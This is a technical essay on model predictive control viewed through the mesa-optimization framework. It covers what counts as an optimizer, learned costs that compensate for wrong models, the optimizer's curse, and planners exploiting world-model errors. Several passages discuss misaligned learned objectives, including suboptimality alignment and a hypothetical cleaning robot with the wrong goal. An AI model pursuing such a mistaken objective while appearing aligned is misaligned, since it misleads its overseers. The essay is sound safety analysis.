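| 2 | 0.16 | (0.32, 0, 0) | (−0.384, −0.256, 0) |
| 3 | −0.064 | (−0.256, 0, 0) | (0.179, 0.154, 0) |

At step 1 the state is zero and the best plan is to do nothing, but the controller applies 0.16. It started from a poor guess and had time to correct most of it, but not all. The state still shrinks over the following steps. Here the search is spread over many decisions, each continuing from the last as the problem changes slightly. Someone who examined a single decision would see one small adjustment and could easily miss the search, but over a longer stretch the controller does seem to meet the definition of an optimizer.

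The boundary is easier to locate for solvers that list plans. A controller that draws one plan and carries it out selects nothing, while one that draws two and takes the better one makes a very weak selection. Hubinger and colleagues suggest measuring optimization by how many times a process cuts the space of options in half, so taking the better of two plans counts as one halving and taking the best of 64 counts as six. Their definition sets no minimum, so a controller that compares two plans is as much an optimizer as one that scores 9,000, even though the second can find plans that are far more unusual.

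### The same actions without a search

When the example plant has no limits, the full search always gives a first action of −1.5x. An engineer who knows this can replace the solver, the model and the cost function with a controller that multiplies the measured state by −1.5, a multiplier that control engineers call a gain. Wentworth mentions controllers like this, which may minimize a cost function under some model without representing the model or searching it.

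An observer can't work out the original objective from the gain. Suppose another engineer uses a horizon of 2 and a stage cost of 3x² + u². The last action is again zero, so the first minimizes u₀² + 3(2x + u₀)², which again gives −1.5x. Two controllers with different objectives and horizons therefore act identically in every state, so more observation wouldn't help.

A table can also replace the search. Suppose the actions must lie between −1 and 1, and the sensor reads from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.01. An engineer runs the solver once for each of the 201 possible readings and stores the first action of each solution. The controller then looks up the current reading and applies the stored action. This is a search in the everyday sense, but the reading alone determines the row, and the controller doesn't compare actions. Hubinger and colleagues state that a model which learns a separate output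 for every input "will never be a mesa-optimizer". The table resembles their bottle cap because all the optimizing happened beforehand.

Tables become impractical as the state grows. With a state of six numbers measured this finely, the table would need about 66 trillion rows, while the search program would hardly get longer. Hubinger and colleagues describe a mesa-optimizer as a compressed form of the policy it carries out, and they expect a preference for short programs to favor search. A preference for fast programs should disfavor it. They also conjecture, while calling it speculative, that the smallest circuit that solves a problem can't be a mesa-optimizer. For the example plant, a single multiplication is both shorter and faster than a search, so neither preference would favor search.

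A compromise is to train a network to imitate the solver. *Empowering Optimal Control with Machine Learning* (2022) describes using MPC solutions to train a network that then replaces the solver and runs very quickly. Beren Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, calls the result amortized optimization, because the computation needed to find solutions is done in advance and serves all later uses. He gives MPC as an example of direct optimization, which works out a new answer for each situation.

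People also substitute quick judgments for search. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* describes players whose quick judgments come from years of practice, which often included slow searches through possible moves. Search shaped those judgments, but the players can make a new one without searching again.

Unlike the gain, a policy trained to imitate the search matches it only approximately, and perhaps only in situations like those in its training data. *Dream-MPC* (2026) notes that amortized policies need less computation to run than a search with the cross-entropy method but often generalize poorly.

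Every rule would count as an optimizer under a simpler definition based only on behavior. For example, the rule u = −1.5x always picks the action u that minimizes (u + 1.5x)², and a similar formula exists for any other rule, including a thermostat's. *Some Nuance on Learned Optimisation in the Real World* makes this point about input-output mappings in general. Such a formula only restates the rule and can't be used to predict what the system would do if part of the system changed.

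The controllers respond differently when the system changes. If the engineer triples the penalty on control action, the controller with a full solver switches to −1.14 at its next control step. The gain stays at −1.5 until someone recalculates it, and updating the table requires 201 new solutions.

How much this distinction matters depends on the risk being considered. As long as the plant and the objective stay the same, a bad objective does exactly as much harm when the controller applies a gain as when it searches. In 2019, Demski thought it was not obviously right to restrict the word "optimizer" to selection, and suspected that systems become agent-like somewhat before they contain a search. Demski's later post, *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, argues that the most useful definition of a mesa-optimizer wouldn't require explicit search. If systems without search can be just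 as dangerous, methods that prevent only search will not protect against them.

Hubinger argued on AXRP that search is a relatively simple procedure that generalizes well, so we might expect training to find it. This is a reason to study search separately, even if one accepts Demski's point.

### What "mesa" adds

An MPC controller in a refinery is an optimizer, at least if its solver searches. It isn't a mesa-optimizer, because a mesa-optimizer is an optimizer that a base optimizer found, and an engineer wrote the controller's program.

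The stronger reason not to count the refinery's engineers as a base optimizer is that they chose the controller's cost function themselves, whereas programmers don't specify a mesa-objective. A weaker reason is that Hubinger and colleagues mostly have in mind a simple training algorithm as the base optimizer, though they allow that some of their arguments also apply to intelligent designers. In favor of counting the engineers, Hubinger and colleagues treat the designer of a bottle cap as an optimizer.

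Many recent controllers fall in between, because people wrote some parts and training produced others:

| System | Model | Objective | Search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refinery MPC | engineers | engineers | engineers |
| Controller by Sacks and Boots | engineers | engineers | hand-written loop, trained update rule |
| DC-MPC | training | hand-written sum of trained estimates | programmers |
| Mesa-optimizer in the strict sense | training | training | training |

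*Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control* (2025) introduces DC-MPC, which plans with a modified form of MPPI and uses a learned world model to predict the results of each plan. A plan's score is the sum of its predicted rewards, with later rewards counting for less, plus the average of several estimates of the reward that will follow the last step. Programmers chose this formula, but trained networks produce the predicted rewards and the estimates.

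Hubinger and colleagues give two examples of neural networks that optimize, and in both, as in model predictive control, researchers built in the search. TreeQN, by Farquhar and colleagues, is a Q-learning agent, meaning that it learns to estimate the total future reward from each action it could take. It calculates those estimates partly by searching a tree of possible futures, which it represents in an internal code instead of as images or positions. The network in Universal Planning Networks, by Srinivas and colleagues, plans by gradient descent. Hubinger and colleagues call TreeQN an optimizer "by design" and offer it as an illustration of what training might produce without a built-in search.

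*Risks from Learned Optimization* is inconsistent about whether a system that combines a hand-written search with a trained objective is a mesa-optimizer. At one point it suggests that building in a search could reduce the benefit of mesa-optimizers, which implies that the built-in search isn't one. Later it discusses a system of this kind and calls it a mesa-optimizer. The looser usage has some logic, because a trained objective can differ from the intended one even when people wrote the search, and that mismatch is the main reason for studying mesa-optimizers.

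The controller by Sacks and Boots is the reverse case, because people specified its objective and training shaped its search method. The learned update rule might still produce plans that score badly, but an engineer can check every plan against the written cost function.

The system in *Bidirectional Model-based Policy Optimization* counts as an optimizer during training but not in evaluation. It plans with MPC while gathering experience for training, but in evaluation the trained policy chooses actions directly. Someone who examined only the training setup could wrongly conclude that the finished agent uses search.

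Flint, Demski, Wentworth and Millidge all discuss planning or control in detail, but none of them calls MPC a mesa-optimizer in the works described here. Their usage fits the strict sense of the term. Millidge frames the question about mesa-optimizers as whether training an amortized system will produce a direct optimizer inside it. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) also uses the word only for trained models, such as one that plans to find a good answer because memorizing an answer for every situation would be harder. It adds that any flexible model trained by gradient descent could come to do this, including one that predicts the next word.

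In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought a fully learned version of Universal Planning Networks was possible because other researchers had already trained recurrent networks to carry out optimization algorithms. They also guessed that a network trained to play chess well without a built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like one. A built-in search should reduce the need to learn one, but it doesn't rule out a second search inside the trained parts. In DC-MPC, for example, a network that estimates what follows the last planned step could in principle do some planning itself, and the hand-written solver would use its output in the same way.

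## The objective: the written cost and what training does to it

An MPC problem has four places where engineers can state what the controller should achieve: the stage cost, the terminal cost, the limits on actions and states, and a target value against which the costs measure error.

*MPC-based Reinforcement Learning for a Simplified Freight Mission of Autonomous Surface Vehicles* (Cai, Kordabad and colleagues, 2021) uses all four to steer a simulated ship along a course around obstacles and then into a dock. The stage cost is mainly the squared distance from the planned course. The terminal cost depends on the ship's distance from the dock and its speed at the end of the plan. Limits cap the force and angle of the thrusters and keep the ship clear of the obstacles. The target is a docking position and heading.

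A limit normally overrides any cost, as if crossing it carried an infinite penalty. This can leave the solver with no allowed plan, as happened with the cart near the wall. Engineers therefore often replace a limit on the state with a very high penalty, as Cai and colleagues do for the obstacles.

The terminal cost is partly a prediction. According to the survey *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it should ideally equal the cost still to come after the horizon, and a good estimate lets the controller use a shorter horizon. In practice, engineers often choose it by rule of thumb or to keep the plant stable. If the plant changes, the right terminal cost usually changes too, even if the goal stays the same.

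Even the stage cost may not be exactly what people want. The survey notes that engineers may substitute a formula that is easier for the solver to handle. *All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal* (Anand, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) adds that a cost for straying from a target usually stands in for the real aim, such as saving money or energy.

### Changing the target

The plant from the earlier example, x_next = 2x + u, shows what the target does. With a horizon of one step, the controller picks the action that minimizes

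x² + u² + P(2x + u)²

where P is the terminal weight. The best action is −2Px/(1 + P), which gives a total of (1 + 4P/(1 + P))x². If the terminal cost is to stand in correctly for everything after the horizon, this total has to equal Px². That requires P² − 4P − 1 = 0, so P is 2 + √5, or about 4.236. The controller then applies −1.618x, which is also the best action over the long run, and the long-run cost from x = 1 is 4.236.

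Suppose an engineer now wants to hold the state at 3 instead of 0. Holding it there takes an action of −3 at every step, since 2 × 3 − 3 = 3. The engineer changes the formula to measure the state from 3 and the action from −3, and leaves the model, the weights and the solver unchanged. From x = 1, the controller applies 0.236, and the plant moves through 2.24, 2.71 and 2.89 towards 3.

The engineer has to change both numbers together. If only the target state changes, the plant settles at about 3.93, because the penalty on action makes the controller brake too weakly.

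NicholasKees and janus call a search algorithm retargetable when its target is an input rather than a fixed part of the procedure. One of their examples is A*, a route-finding algorithm that takes a destination and uses the estimated distance to it to guide the search. Another is Monte Carlo tree search, common in game-playing programs, where the target is a function that evaluates positions. MPC is also retargetable. LeWorldModel, for instance, can pursue a new goal image without retraining.

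An ordinary thermostat also has an adjustable setpoint, so a changeable target doesn't prove that a system searches. An MPC controller can adapt to larger changes. An engineer can give it a new limit, or replace the squared error with the price of electricity, and it will find suitable plans as long as the solver can handle the new formula. A fixed gain would have to be recalculated.

NicholasKees and janus argue that any general-purpose search needs to take its target as an input. They add that even a network trained for a single goal could benefit from this if it breaks problems into parts, since each part has its own target. A separate target would give researchers something specific to look for inside a network. But they wrote in 2022 that nobody knew what form a target would take in a learned search, or how the rest of the search would use it.

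### A cost tuned around a wrong model

So far a person has set the cost. Training can also set it, usually by running the controller, measuring how well the plant performs, and adjusting the numbers in the cost to improve the result.

Suppose the controller's model wrongly predicts that the next state is 2.5x + u, while the plant follows 2x + u. With the correct terminal weight of 4.236, the controller overestimates how fast the state will grow and overcorrects. It applies −2.02x, and the long-run cost starting from x = 1 rises to 5.09.

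Training could fix this without changing the model. Lowering the terminal weight to 1.835 would make the controller brake less, and the two errors would then cancel exactly.

| Controller's model | Terminal weight P | First action from x = 1 | Actual next state | Long-run cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2x + u (correct) | 4.236 (correct) | −1.618 | 0.382 | 4.236 |
| 2.5x + u | 4.236 (correct) | −2.023 | −0.023 | 5.09 |
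| 2.5x + u | 1.835 (tuned) | −1.618 | 0.382 | 4.236 |
| 2x + u (correct) | 1.835 (tuned) | −1.294 | 0.706 | 5.33 |

The last column follows from the action. If the controller applies −K times the state, the plant's state shrinks to 2 − K times its previous value at each step, and the costs add up to (1 + K²)/(1 − (2 − K)²).

The controllers in the first and third rows act identically in every state, so they get the same training score. But if an engineer later measures the plant more carefully and installs the correct model, the tuned controller's cost rises by 26%, to 5.33. That is higher than the cost in the second row, where the controller used the wrong model without tuning.

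The plant can also change. Suppose wear makes the state grow by a factor of 2.5, as the model already assumes. The lowest possible cost from x = 1 is then 6.41. A controller with the original terminal weight has a cost of 6.59, but the tuned controller has a cost of 16.29.

Editing the written cost can have an even larger effect. If an engineer triples the penalty on action and leaves the terminal weight at 1.835, the controller with the wrong model applies only −0.95x, and the state of the original plant grows by about 5% per step. With a terminal weight of 4.236, the same edit gives −1.46x, which still brings the state to zero.

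### The theorem of Gros and Zanon

Gros and Zanon (2019), in *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning*, proved that, under certain conditions, adjusting an MPC controller's stage and terminal costs can make it produce the best policy for the real plant even when its model is wrong. The result covers a very wide range of problems, including ones with random disturbances.

The adjustment uses two quantities that describe the real plant. V*(x) is the lowest long-run cost that any controller could achieve from state x. Q*(x, u) is the lowest long-run cost if the first action is u, whether or not u is a good choice. V* is therefore the smallest value of Q* over all actions. If f̂ is the wrong model, the adjusted stage cost is

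L̂(x, u) = Q*(x, u) − V*(f̂(x, u))

and the terminal cost is V*. (This is the version without randomness or discounting. The general version uses expected values, and later costs may count for less.)

The proof works by cancellation. For a horizon of two steps, the controller minimizes

[Q*(x₀, u₀) − V*(x₁)] + [Q*(x₁, u₁) − V*(x₂)] + V*(x₂)

where x₁ and x₂ are the states that the wrong model predicts. The two V*(x₂) terms cancel, which leaves

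Q*(x₀, u₀) + [Q*(x₁, u₁) − V*(x₁)]

The bracket can't be negative, because V* is the smallest value of Q*, and the bracket is zero when u₁ is the best action at x₁. The first term is smallest when u₀ is the best action for the real plant, so the plan begins with the right action however wrong the prediction of x₁ is. A longer horizon only adds more such brackets.

For the scalar plant with the wrong model 2.5x + u, the adjusted stage cost is −8.53x² − 4.24xu + u². Combined with that model and a terminal cost of 4.236x², it gives the correct control law, u = −1.618x, even though its first term, read alone, seems to reward the controller for keeping the state far from zero.

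Adjusting only the terminal weight was enough in the table because the horizon was one step. The tuned weight would have to be 0.154 for a horizon of two steps and −0.119 for three, and a negative weight would make the terminal cost favor plans that end far from zero. The theorem's version uses the same two formulas for every horizon.

Several conditions apply:

- The real problem must have a finite lowest cost, at least from some states.
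- If the real plant's best policy runs inside the wrong model, the predicted states must stay where V* is finite. A model that predicts that the best policy will break a hard limit fails this condition.
- The controller's cost and limits must be flexible enough to represent L̂ and V*.
- To leave out the terminal cost and use an infinite horizon, V* must also shrink to zero along the predicted path, which roughly means that the wrong model must settle under the best policy.

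Gros and Zanon give an example in which the last condition fails. The plant's next state is x + u, the stage cost is x² + 2u², and the best action is −0.5x. Their wrong model predicts 2x + u, so under the best policy the predicted state grows by half at every step. A controller looking for a policy that makes the predicted state settle arrives at −1.33x. Starting from x = 1 on the real plant, this policy has a cost of 5.125, compared with 2 for the best policy.

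The theorem shows that a suitable cost exists but doesn't give a practical way to find one. Calculating L̂ requires Q*, and anyone who had Q* could choose the best action directly from it. Gros and Zanon say that in most non-trivial practical cases no setting of the controller's parameters matches the adjusted costs exactly. They therefore use reinforcement learning to adjust the parameters from the costs the plant actually incurs, and accept an approximate result.

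In their first simulation, random disturbances keep pushing one state below its lower limit. Training could change the model, the limits and part of the cost, and the controller learned to avoid these high-cost violations even though the model didn't converge to the real process. When the model was fixed, training mostly tightened the limits, and the controller improved less.

The second simulation is an evaporator that has to keep its product above a minimum concentration while the feed and the temperatures vary. The trained controller's running cost was about 7% lower than that of a controller tuned by an existing method. It kept the concentration higher, so the product fell below the minimum less often. When Gros and Zanon made the simulated process match the model exactly in another run, training barely changed the parameters. This suggests that training in the main run was correcting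 for a mismatch between the model and the process.

### How far tuning can go

Kordabad, Zanon and Gros (2022), in *Equivalence of Optimality Criteria for Markov Decision Process and Model Predictive Control*, extended the theorem to controllers that plan over a short horizon without discounting, even when the real objective runs forever and discounts the future. They tested it on an investment problem whose exact solution is to invest 30.6% of output in each period. The controller used an incorrect model in which a fifth of every investment disappears, yet with the adjusted costs its policy matched the exact solution. *Intersection of Reinforcement Learning and Bayesian Optimization for Intelligent Control* (2025) makes a similar argument and emphasizes that engineers can adjust the costs without accurately identifying the model's error.

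These results assume a cost that can take any shape. In *Learning-based MPC from Big Data Using Reinforcement Learning*, Sawant, Anand and colleagues (2023) tested a simple quadratic cost instead. They gave controllers increasingly inaccurate models of three simulated systems, including a pendulum that must swing upright. Tuning only the cost made up for small model errors but not large ones. Tuning the cost and model together did better, and on the simplest system it came close to the best possible performance at every level of error. Sawant and colleagues note that a model tuned this way is unlikely to be the best predictor, since training adjusts it only for control performance.

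Anand and colleagues studied the opposite arrangement, in which the objective stays fixed and training adjusts the model. They proved that the best-fitting model need not lead to the best decisions, and that more than one model can lead to them. In a simulation of heat pumps in a Norwegian house, they started with a model fitted to data and tuned it for lower electricity costs and better comfort, which improved performance by about 9%.

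Training could have produced the controller in the third row of the table in two ways. It might have started with a wrong model and changed the cost to compensate, or started with a wrong cost and changed the model. The finished controller is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from its numbers which part training changed.

Recent work mostly treats this freedom as useful. *Cost-Matching Model Predictive Control for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) uses a single set of parameters for both the model and the costs and trains them all together. *GP--RL--MPC* (2026) changes only the terminal cost. Over five runs, the learned terminal cost reduced the controller's error score by 77% to 86% compared with a controller with the same short horizon and no terminal cost. Tuning only the terminal cost is probably the least worrying kind of tuning, because zero is usually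 a poor estimate of the costs beyond the horizon, and training replaces it with a better one.

In one test from *Policy Optimization with Differentiable MPC* (2026), the real objective includes a penalty on energy use that the controller's cost formula leaves out. After training, the controller's cost under the real objective was 10,594.67, about 0.05% above the best possible 10,589.24. An engineer who read only the cost formula would not learn that the controller performs almost optimally on an objective that penalizes energy use.

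### Why a limited planner may need a different goal

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) had noticed something similar before the theorem, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. They concluded that a designer often should not give an artificial agent the designer's own goal if the agent is limited in some way, and that the best goal to give it depends on the limitation.

Sorg and colleagues' main test case is a simulated bird that looks for worms in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. The designer cares only about the number of worms eaten. In the first experiment, the bird can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. If the worm is farther away than that, every action looks equally good and the bird moves at random. Sorg and colleagues added a bonus for actions the bird hadn't recently taken in the same place, which made it explore more systematically. The bonus helped most at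 intermediate planning depths. It made no difference when the bird couldn't plan at all, or when it could plan eight or more steps ahead, which was enough to reach the worm from anywhere in the grid.

In the second experiment, the bird can plan as far ahead as it likes but can't see the worm until it reaches it.

| Reward inside the agent | Worms eaten per 100,000 steps |
| --- | --- |
| None (random movement) | 600 |
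| The designer's goal | about 1 |
| Best reward found | 7,450 |
| Designer's goal, with a model that tracks where the worm could be | 11,530 |

The best reward found puts almost seven times as much weight on novelty as on eating. Read literally, it describes a bird that mostly wants variety, but the designer chose it only because it leads the bird to eat more worms.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that the benefit of a different goal disappears as the agent's limits disappear. Gros and Zanon's theorem agrees with this for model error, since L̂ becomes the original stage cost when the model is exact and either costs are undiscounted or the controller uses the same discount. In a companion paper, *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis adjust the agent's reward by gradient ascent while it acts, so a simple optimization process sets the planner's goal.

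Cai and colleagues deliberately gave their ship's controller a different cost from the one used in training. The training cost switches from following the course to docking once the ship is close to the dock. The controller's cost always includes both aims, because a sudden switch would make its problem much harder to solve. The mission also lasts about 550 steps, while the controller plans only 60 ahead, and its model doesn't match the ship exactly. For these reasons, they consider it rational for the two costs to differ.

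### How close this comes to a mesa-objective

In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, the long-run cost that training measures is the base objective, and the cost inside the controller corresponds to the mesa-objective. The tuned controller in the table is close to what they call suboptimality alignment, in which a flaw in a system's reasoning makes it behave well in training despite having the wrong objective. They imagine a cleaning robot whose objective is to reduce the total amount of stuff in existence. It cleans the room as long as it wrongly believes that the dirt it collects is destroyed. Correcting this belief would make the robot less useful, just as giving the tuned controller the correct model raises its cost from 4.236 to 5.33.

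Training that rewards only performance favors any combination of internal cost and model that works, whether or not each is right separately, and many combinations work. This seems to be the part of the comparison most likely to carry over to other systems. A difference between the internal cost and the base objective is therefore weak evidence of a problem by itself, since in most of the examples here the difference is why the controller does well.

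The size of the difference also matters. In the table, training changed one weight and the controller still aimed for zero, so after the model was corrected it approached the right target too slowly. The red-door agent is more serious because it competently pursues the wrong thing. Tuning can move the effective target somewhat, as it did when the evaporator's controller held the concentration above the required minimum. But an engineer chose the form of these costs and training could only adjust the numbers in it, so no setting of P would make the controller pursue something unrelated.

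Engineers can also read the tuned cost, which is a large advantage over a trained network, but they can't interpret it on its own. Gros and Zanon prove that many different costs lead to the same actions. One can add any function of the current state to the stage cost, subtract the same function of the predicted next state, and add the function's value at the final state to the terminal cost. These changes cancel along any plan, except for a term that depends only on the starting state, which the controller can't affect.

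For the scalar plant with the correct model, using 0.5x² as the function changes the stage cost from x² + u² to −0.5x² − 2xu + 0.5u² and raises the terminal weight from 4.236 to 4.736. The first stage cost penalizes distance from zero and the second appears to reward it, but both controllers apply u = −1.618x. To understand a stage cost, an engineer therefore has to work out which actions it leads to when combined with the model and the terminal cost.

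With MPC, an engineer can check for this fault by swapping in a better model in simulation and seeing whether the score falls. Even before that test, the tuned controller's predictions would reveal the fault. From x = 1 it predicts a next state of 0.88 and a total cost of 5.05, while the real values are 0.38 and 4.236. Someone who looked only at actions and scores would miss this. With a trained network, researchers would first have to find the model and the objective, if it has them.

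The cost can also be trained to describe what people want instead of whatever makes the controller perform well. *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences* (2025) fits a cost to people's choices between pairs of trajectories and then uses it directly in the controller. In its case studies, 50 trajectories and a few hundred comparisons gave good results. Since people judge what the plant did and not what the model predicted, such a cost should depend less on errors in the model, but it can still be wrong in situations the comparisons didn't cover.

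Even the advantage of readability may shrink as these methods improve. Sawant and colleagues suggest using neural networks when a cost is too simple to make up for large model errors, and *High-Dimensional Surrogate Modeling for Closed-Loop Learning of Neural-Network-Parameterized Model Predictive Control* (2025) already tunes a controller that contains a neural network by trial and error on the plant's measured performance. The theorem favors flexible costs because they can correct for more kinds of error, but a cost with thousands of trained parameters is much harder to read than a single weight of 1.835, even when an engineer knows where in the program to find it.

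## The model: what the search relies on and where it fails

A model lets a controller compare plans without trying them. This matters most when a bad plan, such as driving the cart into the wall, would be hard or impossible to undo.

One model can also serve many objectives, which helps make MPC retargetable. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) describes training a world model once on recorded trajectories and then using it for tasks chosen only at run time.

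The solver compares predicted results, not actual ones. Demski points out in *Selection vs Control* that such a system can therefore be assessed by how well the search picks high-value options within its model, or by how well the controller achieves its goals in the real environment. A solver can find the exact minimum of the predicted cost while the controller fails to achieve those goals.

### What feedback can correct

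Small prediction errors usually do little harm. If the model in the previous section's one-step controller, with its terminal weight of 4.236, multiplies the state by m instead of by 2, the controller applies −0.809m times the state. The real state is then multiplied by 2 − 0.809m at each step, and it converges to zero for any m between about 1.24 and 3.71. The controller can tolerate such poor predictions because it measures the state again before every action. At m = 1.2 its correction is too weak, and the state grows by about 3% per step.

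*Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (Moldenhauer, Worthmann and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for nonlinear plants with squared costs. It assumes that the model is exact at the target and that its error grows at most in proportion to the size of the state and action. The result guarantees that the real plant still settles at the target with little extra cost, but only if that proportion is small enough. Earlier guarantees of this type generally weakened as the horizon grew, but this one doesn't require a more accurate model for a longer horizon. For a simulated pendulum, it covers every horizon of 45 steps or more, though the mismatch there was only about 1.5 parts per million and the bounds may be fairly conservative.

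A constant error needs a different correction. If a disturbance missing from the model adds 1 to the state at every step, a controller that applies −1.618x settles at 1.618 instead of zero. Engineers can add a disturbance observer, which estimates the persistent gap between predicted and measured states and includes it in later predictions. The controller would then hold the state at zero with a constant action of −1. *Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation* (2023) describes disturbance observers as one of the routine ways to make the plant converge to its target.

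In all these cases the model still ranks plans roughly correctly. Feedback can't do much if the model ranks a bad plan first. Suppose a robot's model leaves out a wall, so the direct route to the goal has a predicted cost of 5 and the route through the door a predicted cost of 9. The robot drives up to the wall, stops, measures its position and plans again. The direct route still has the lower predicted cost, so the robot pushes against the wall. The measurement corrects the starting point for the next search but not the mistaken prediction. If the bad plan had sent the robot down a staircase, the fall might have left it unable to plan again.

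*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that only the part of the model's error that varies from plan to plan affects which plan the search chooses. If the model overestimated both routes by 100, the robot would still make the same choice.

### Why the best-looking plan is overrated

Suppose every available plan has a true cost of 10, and the model predicts each plan's cost with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The predictions are right on average, but the controller picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost, and the model has probably underestimated that plan's cost by a large amount.

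That error grows with the number of plans. For a single plan, the chance that the prediction is no more than t below the real cost is Φ(t), the share of a normal distribution that lies below t. For N independent plans, the chance that this holds for all of them is Φ(t)^N. Setting this to one half and solving for t gives the median error of the winning plan, which is 1.5 for 10 plans (Φ(t) = 0.933) and 3.2 for 1,000 plans (Φ(t) = 0.9993).

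| Plans compared | Predicted cost of the best-looking plan | Its real cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | about 8.5 | 10 |
| 100 | about 7.5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | about 6.8 | 10 |

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces their illustration, in which three options are all worth zero. With the same kind of errors, the highest of the three estimates is 0.85 too high on average.

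Every plan in the table is equally good, so the larger search only pushes the predicted cost of the chosen plan further below its real cost. When plans differ, a larger search can also lead to a worse choice. Suppose one plan has a real cost of 8 and all the others 10. In a set of 10 plans, the better plan has the lowest predicted cost about 67% of the time. In a set of 1,000, this happens only about 12% of the time, because its prediction must be lower than 999 others. The average real cost of the chosen plan rises from about 8.7 to 9.8, even though its predicted cost falls.

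A real search would usually find more good plans as it grew, which works against this effect. Large differences between plans also help, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their original figures, confirm that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart. If the good plan cost 4 instead of 8, the search would almost always choose it, even from among 1,000 plans.

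The figures also depend on the errors being independent. Similar plans tend to have similar errors, so 1,000 slight variations of one plan give the controller far fewer than 1,000 independent chances to find a plan whose cost the model underestimates. The cross-entropy method produces many such variations as it narrows its search, but it narrows towards plans with low predicted costs, where the model may be most wrong. Jia and colleagues prove their version of the selection effect only for a set of plans fixed in advance, and treat it as a hypothesis to test for planners whose samples depend on earlier predictions.

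### When a longer search makes the plan worse

An adversarial example is an input optimized until a neural network confidently misclassifies it. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, found that planning can produce the same kind of error. They call a plan adversarial if the world model predicts that it will reach the goal but the plan fails when carried out.

Tian and colleagues' main test used the Wall task, in which an agent has to go through a door between two rooms. The planner was the cross-entropy method with 300 plans per round, and the world model was DINO-WM, which makes its predictions in the features of a pretrained image network. On each of 148 problems, they carried out the current plan after every round, always from the same start. The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted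 cost kept falling throughout. At round 30, the current plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. Wherever the researchers could compare a successful earlier plan with the failing final one, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost.

The size of the effect varied a lot across the thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved at some point, while the other six lost at most 8%, and two of those lost none. Replanning recovered some failures. Compared with using a single plan, it raised success from 64% to 70% on a task where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 77% to 85% on a second two-room task.

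On Wall, they traced the problem to the training data. The recorded images showed the agent moving two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions showed it moving only one. The model learned both rates and predicted only half the actual change in the agent's position for each action. Its error on held-out data looked normal, but the planner exploited the mistake because plans with overly large actions had low predicted costs.

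Jia and colleagues asked whether planners fail because they never find a good plan or because they assign it too high a cost. They built tasks from short stretches of recorded demonstrations, so each task had a known solution, and scored that solution with the planner's cost function.

On the block-pushing task PushT, most failures came from the search. In 17 of 20 failures, the known solution had a lower predicted cost than any of the 900 plans the researchers had recorded from the search. On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the failures came from inaccurate predictions. In all 67 failures with DINO-WM, the planner had considered a plan whose predicted cost was no higher than the known solution's. The known solutions had a real cost of 0 but a predicted cost of about 0.58, compared with 0.32 for the plans the planner chose.

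Quadrupling the size of the search raised successes on PushT from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Metaworld it lowered the predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks, but successes fell from 45 to 43. With a second world model, Metaworld successes rose from 27 to 34, which could easily be chance. More search therefore seems to help when the model ranks plans well and the solver hasn't found a good one, but it does little to make up for bad rankings.

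Chen's test of different numbers of updates at a single decision points the same way but is much smaller. Across eight PushT scenes and two versions of a world model, four, eight and twelve updates led to 9, 8 and 7 successes out of 16. Every change occurred in the same scene. In that scene, with one version of the model, four updates produced a plan that had a predicted cost of 19.7 and succeeded, while eight updates lowered the predicted cost to 10.3 but the attempt failed. A single scene can't establish a trend, and Chen notes that the cause might be how the cost measures distance, or a later decision, rather than the model's predictions.

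### Whether a better model would be enough

A more accurate model should make such mistakes smaller, but it may not eliminate them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if one policy does better than another in the model but worse in the real environment. A policy here is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

The paper proves that if the agent can choose from all the small variations of some policy, a model must either rank every pair of policies correctly, treat all policies as equally good, or rank at least one pair in the wrong order. Considering only policies that are close to optimal doesn't avoid the problem.

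This result counts even tiny reversals, so it alone doesn't show that planning with a learned model is dangerous. A second theorem limits how large the reversals can be. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and the model's probability for any outcome of a single step is off by at most 0.01. For a planner with an effective horizon of up to 11 steps, one policy can't beat another by more than 1 unit of reward in the model and lose to it by more than 1 unit in the environment. If the probabilities are off by at most 0.0001, the same guarantee holds for up to 101 steps, so a model a hundred times more accurate supports a horizon only about nine times as long. Both theorems assume finite numbers of states and actions, so they don't directly cover robots with continuous movements.

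### Remedies and their measured effects

Tian and colleagues compared several remedies on the Wall task, each time carrying out a single plan without replanning:

| Change | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 39% |
| Twice as many rounds | 28% |
| Three times as many plans per round | 45% |
| Keeping actions within the range of the training data | 52% |
| Stopping at the best round | 56% |
| Penalizing plans on which five models disagree | 61% |
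| Round-trip check | 76% |
| Training the model further on corrected positions | 82% |

The round-trip check uses a small extra network, trained on real recordings, that estimates the total action between two consecutive states. The planner applies this network to the world model's predicted states and penalizes a plan if the estimated actions differ from the plan's actions. The check added at most 3.1% to planning time on the tasks where this was measured. It improved all seven planners that had lost many of their solved problems, though the gains for two were small enough to be due to chance. It did not reliably help planners with few adversarial plans, and on one maze task success fell from 100% to 92%.

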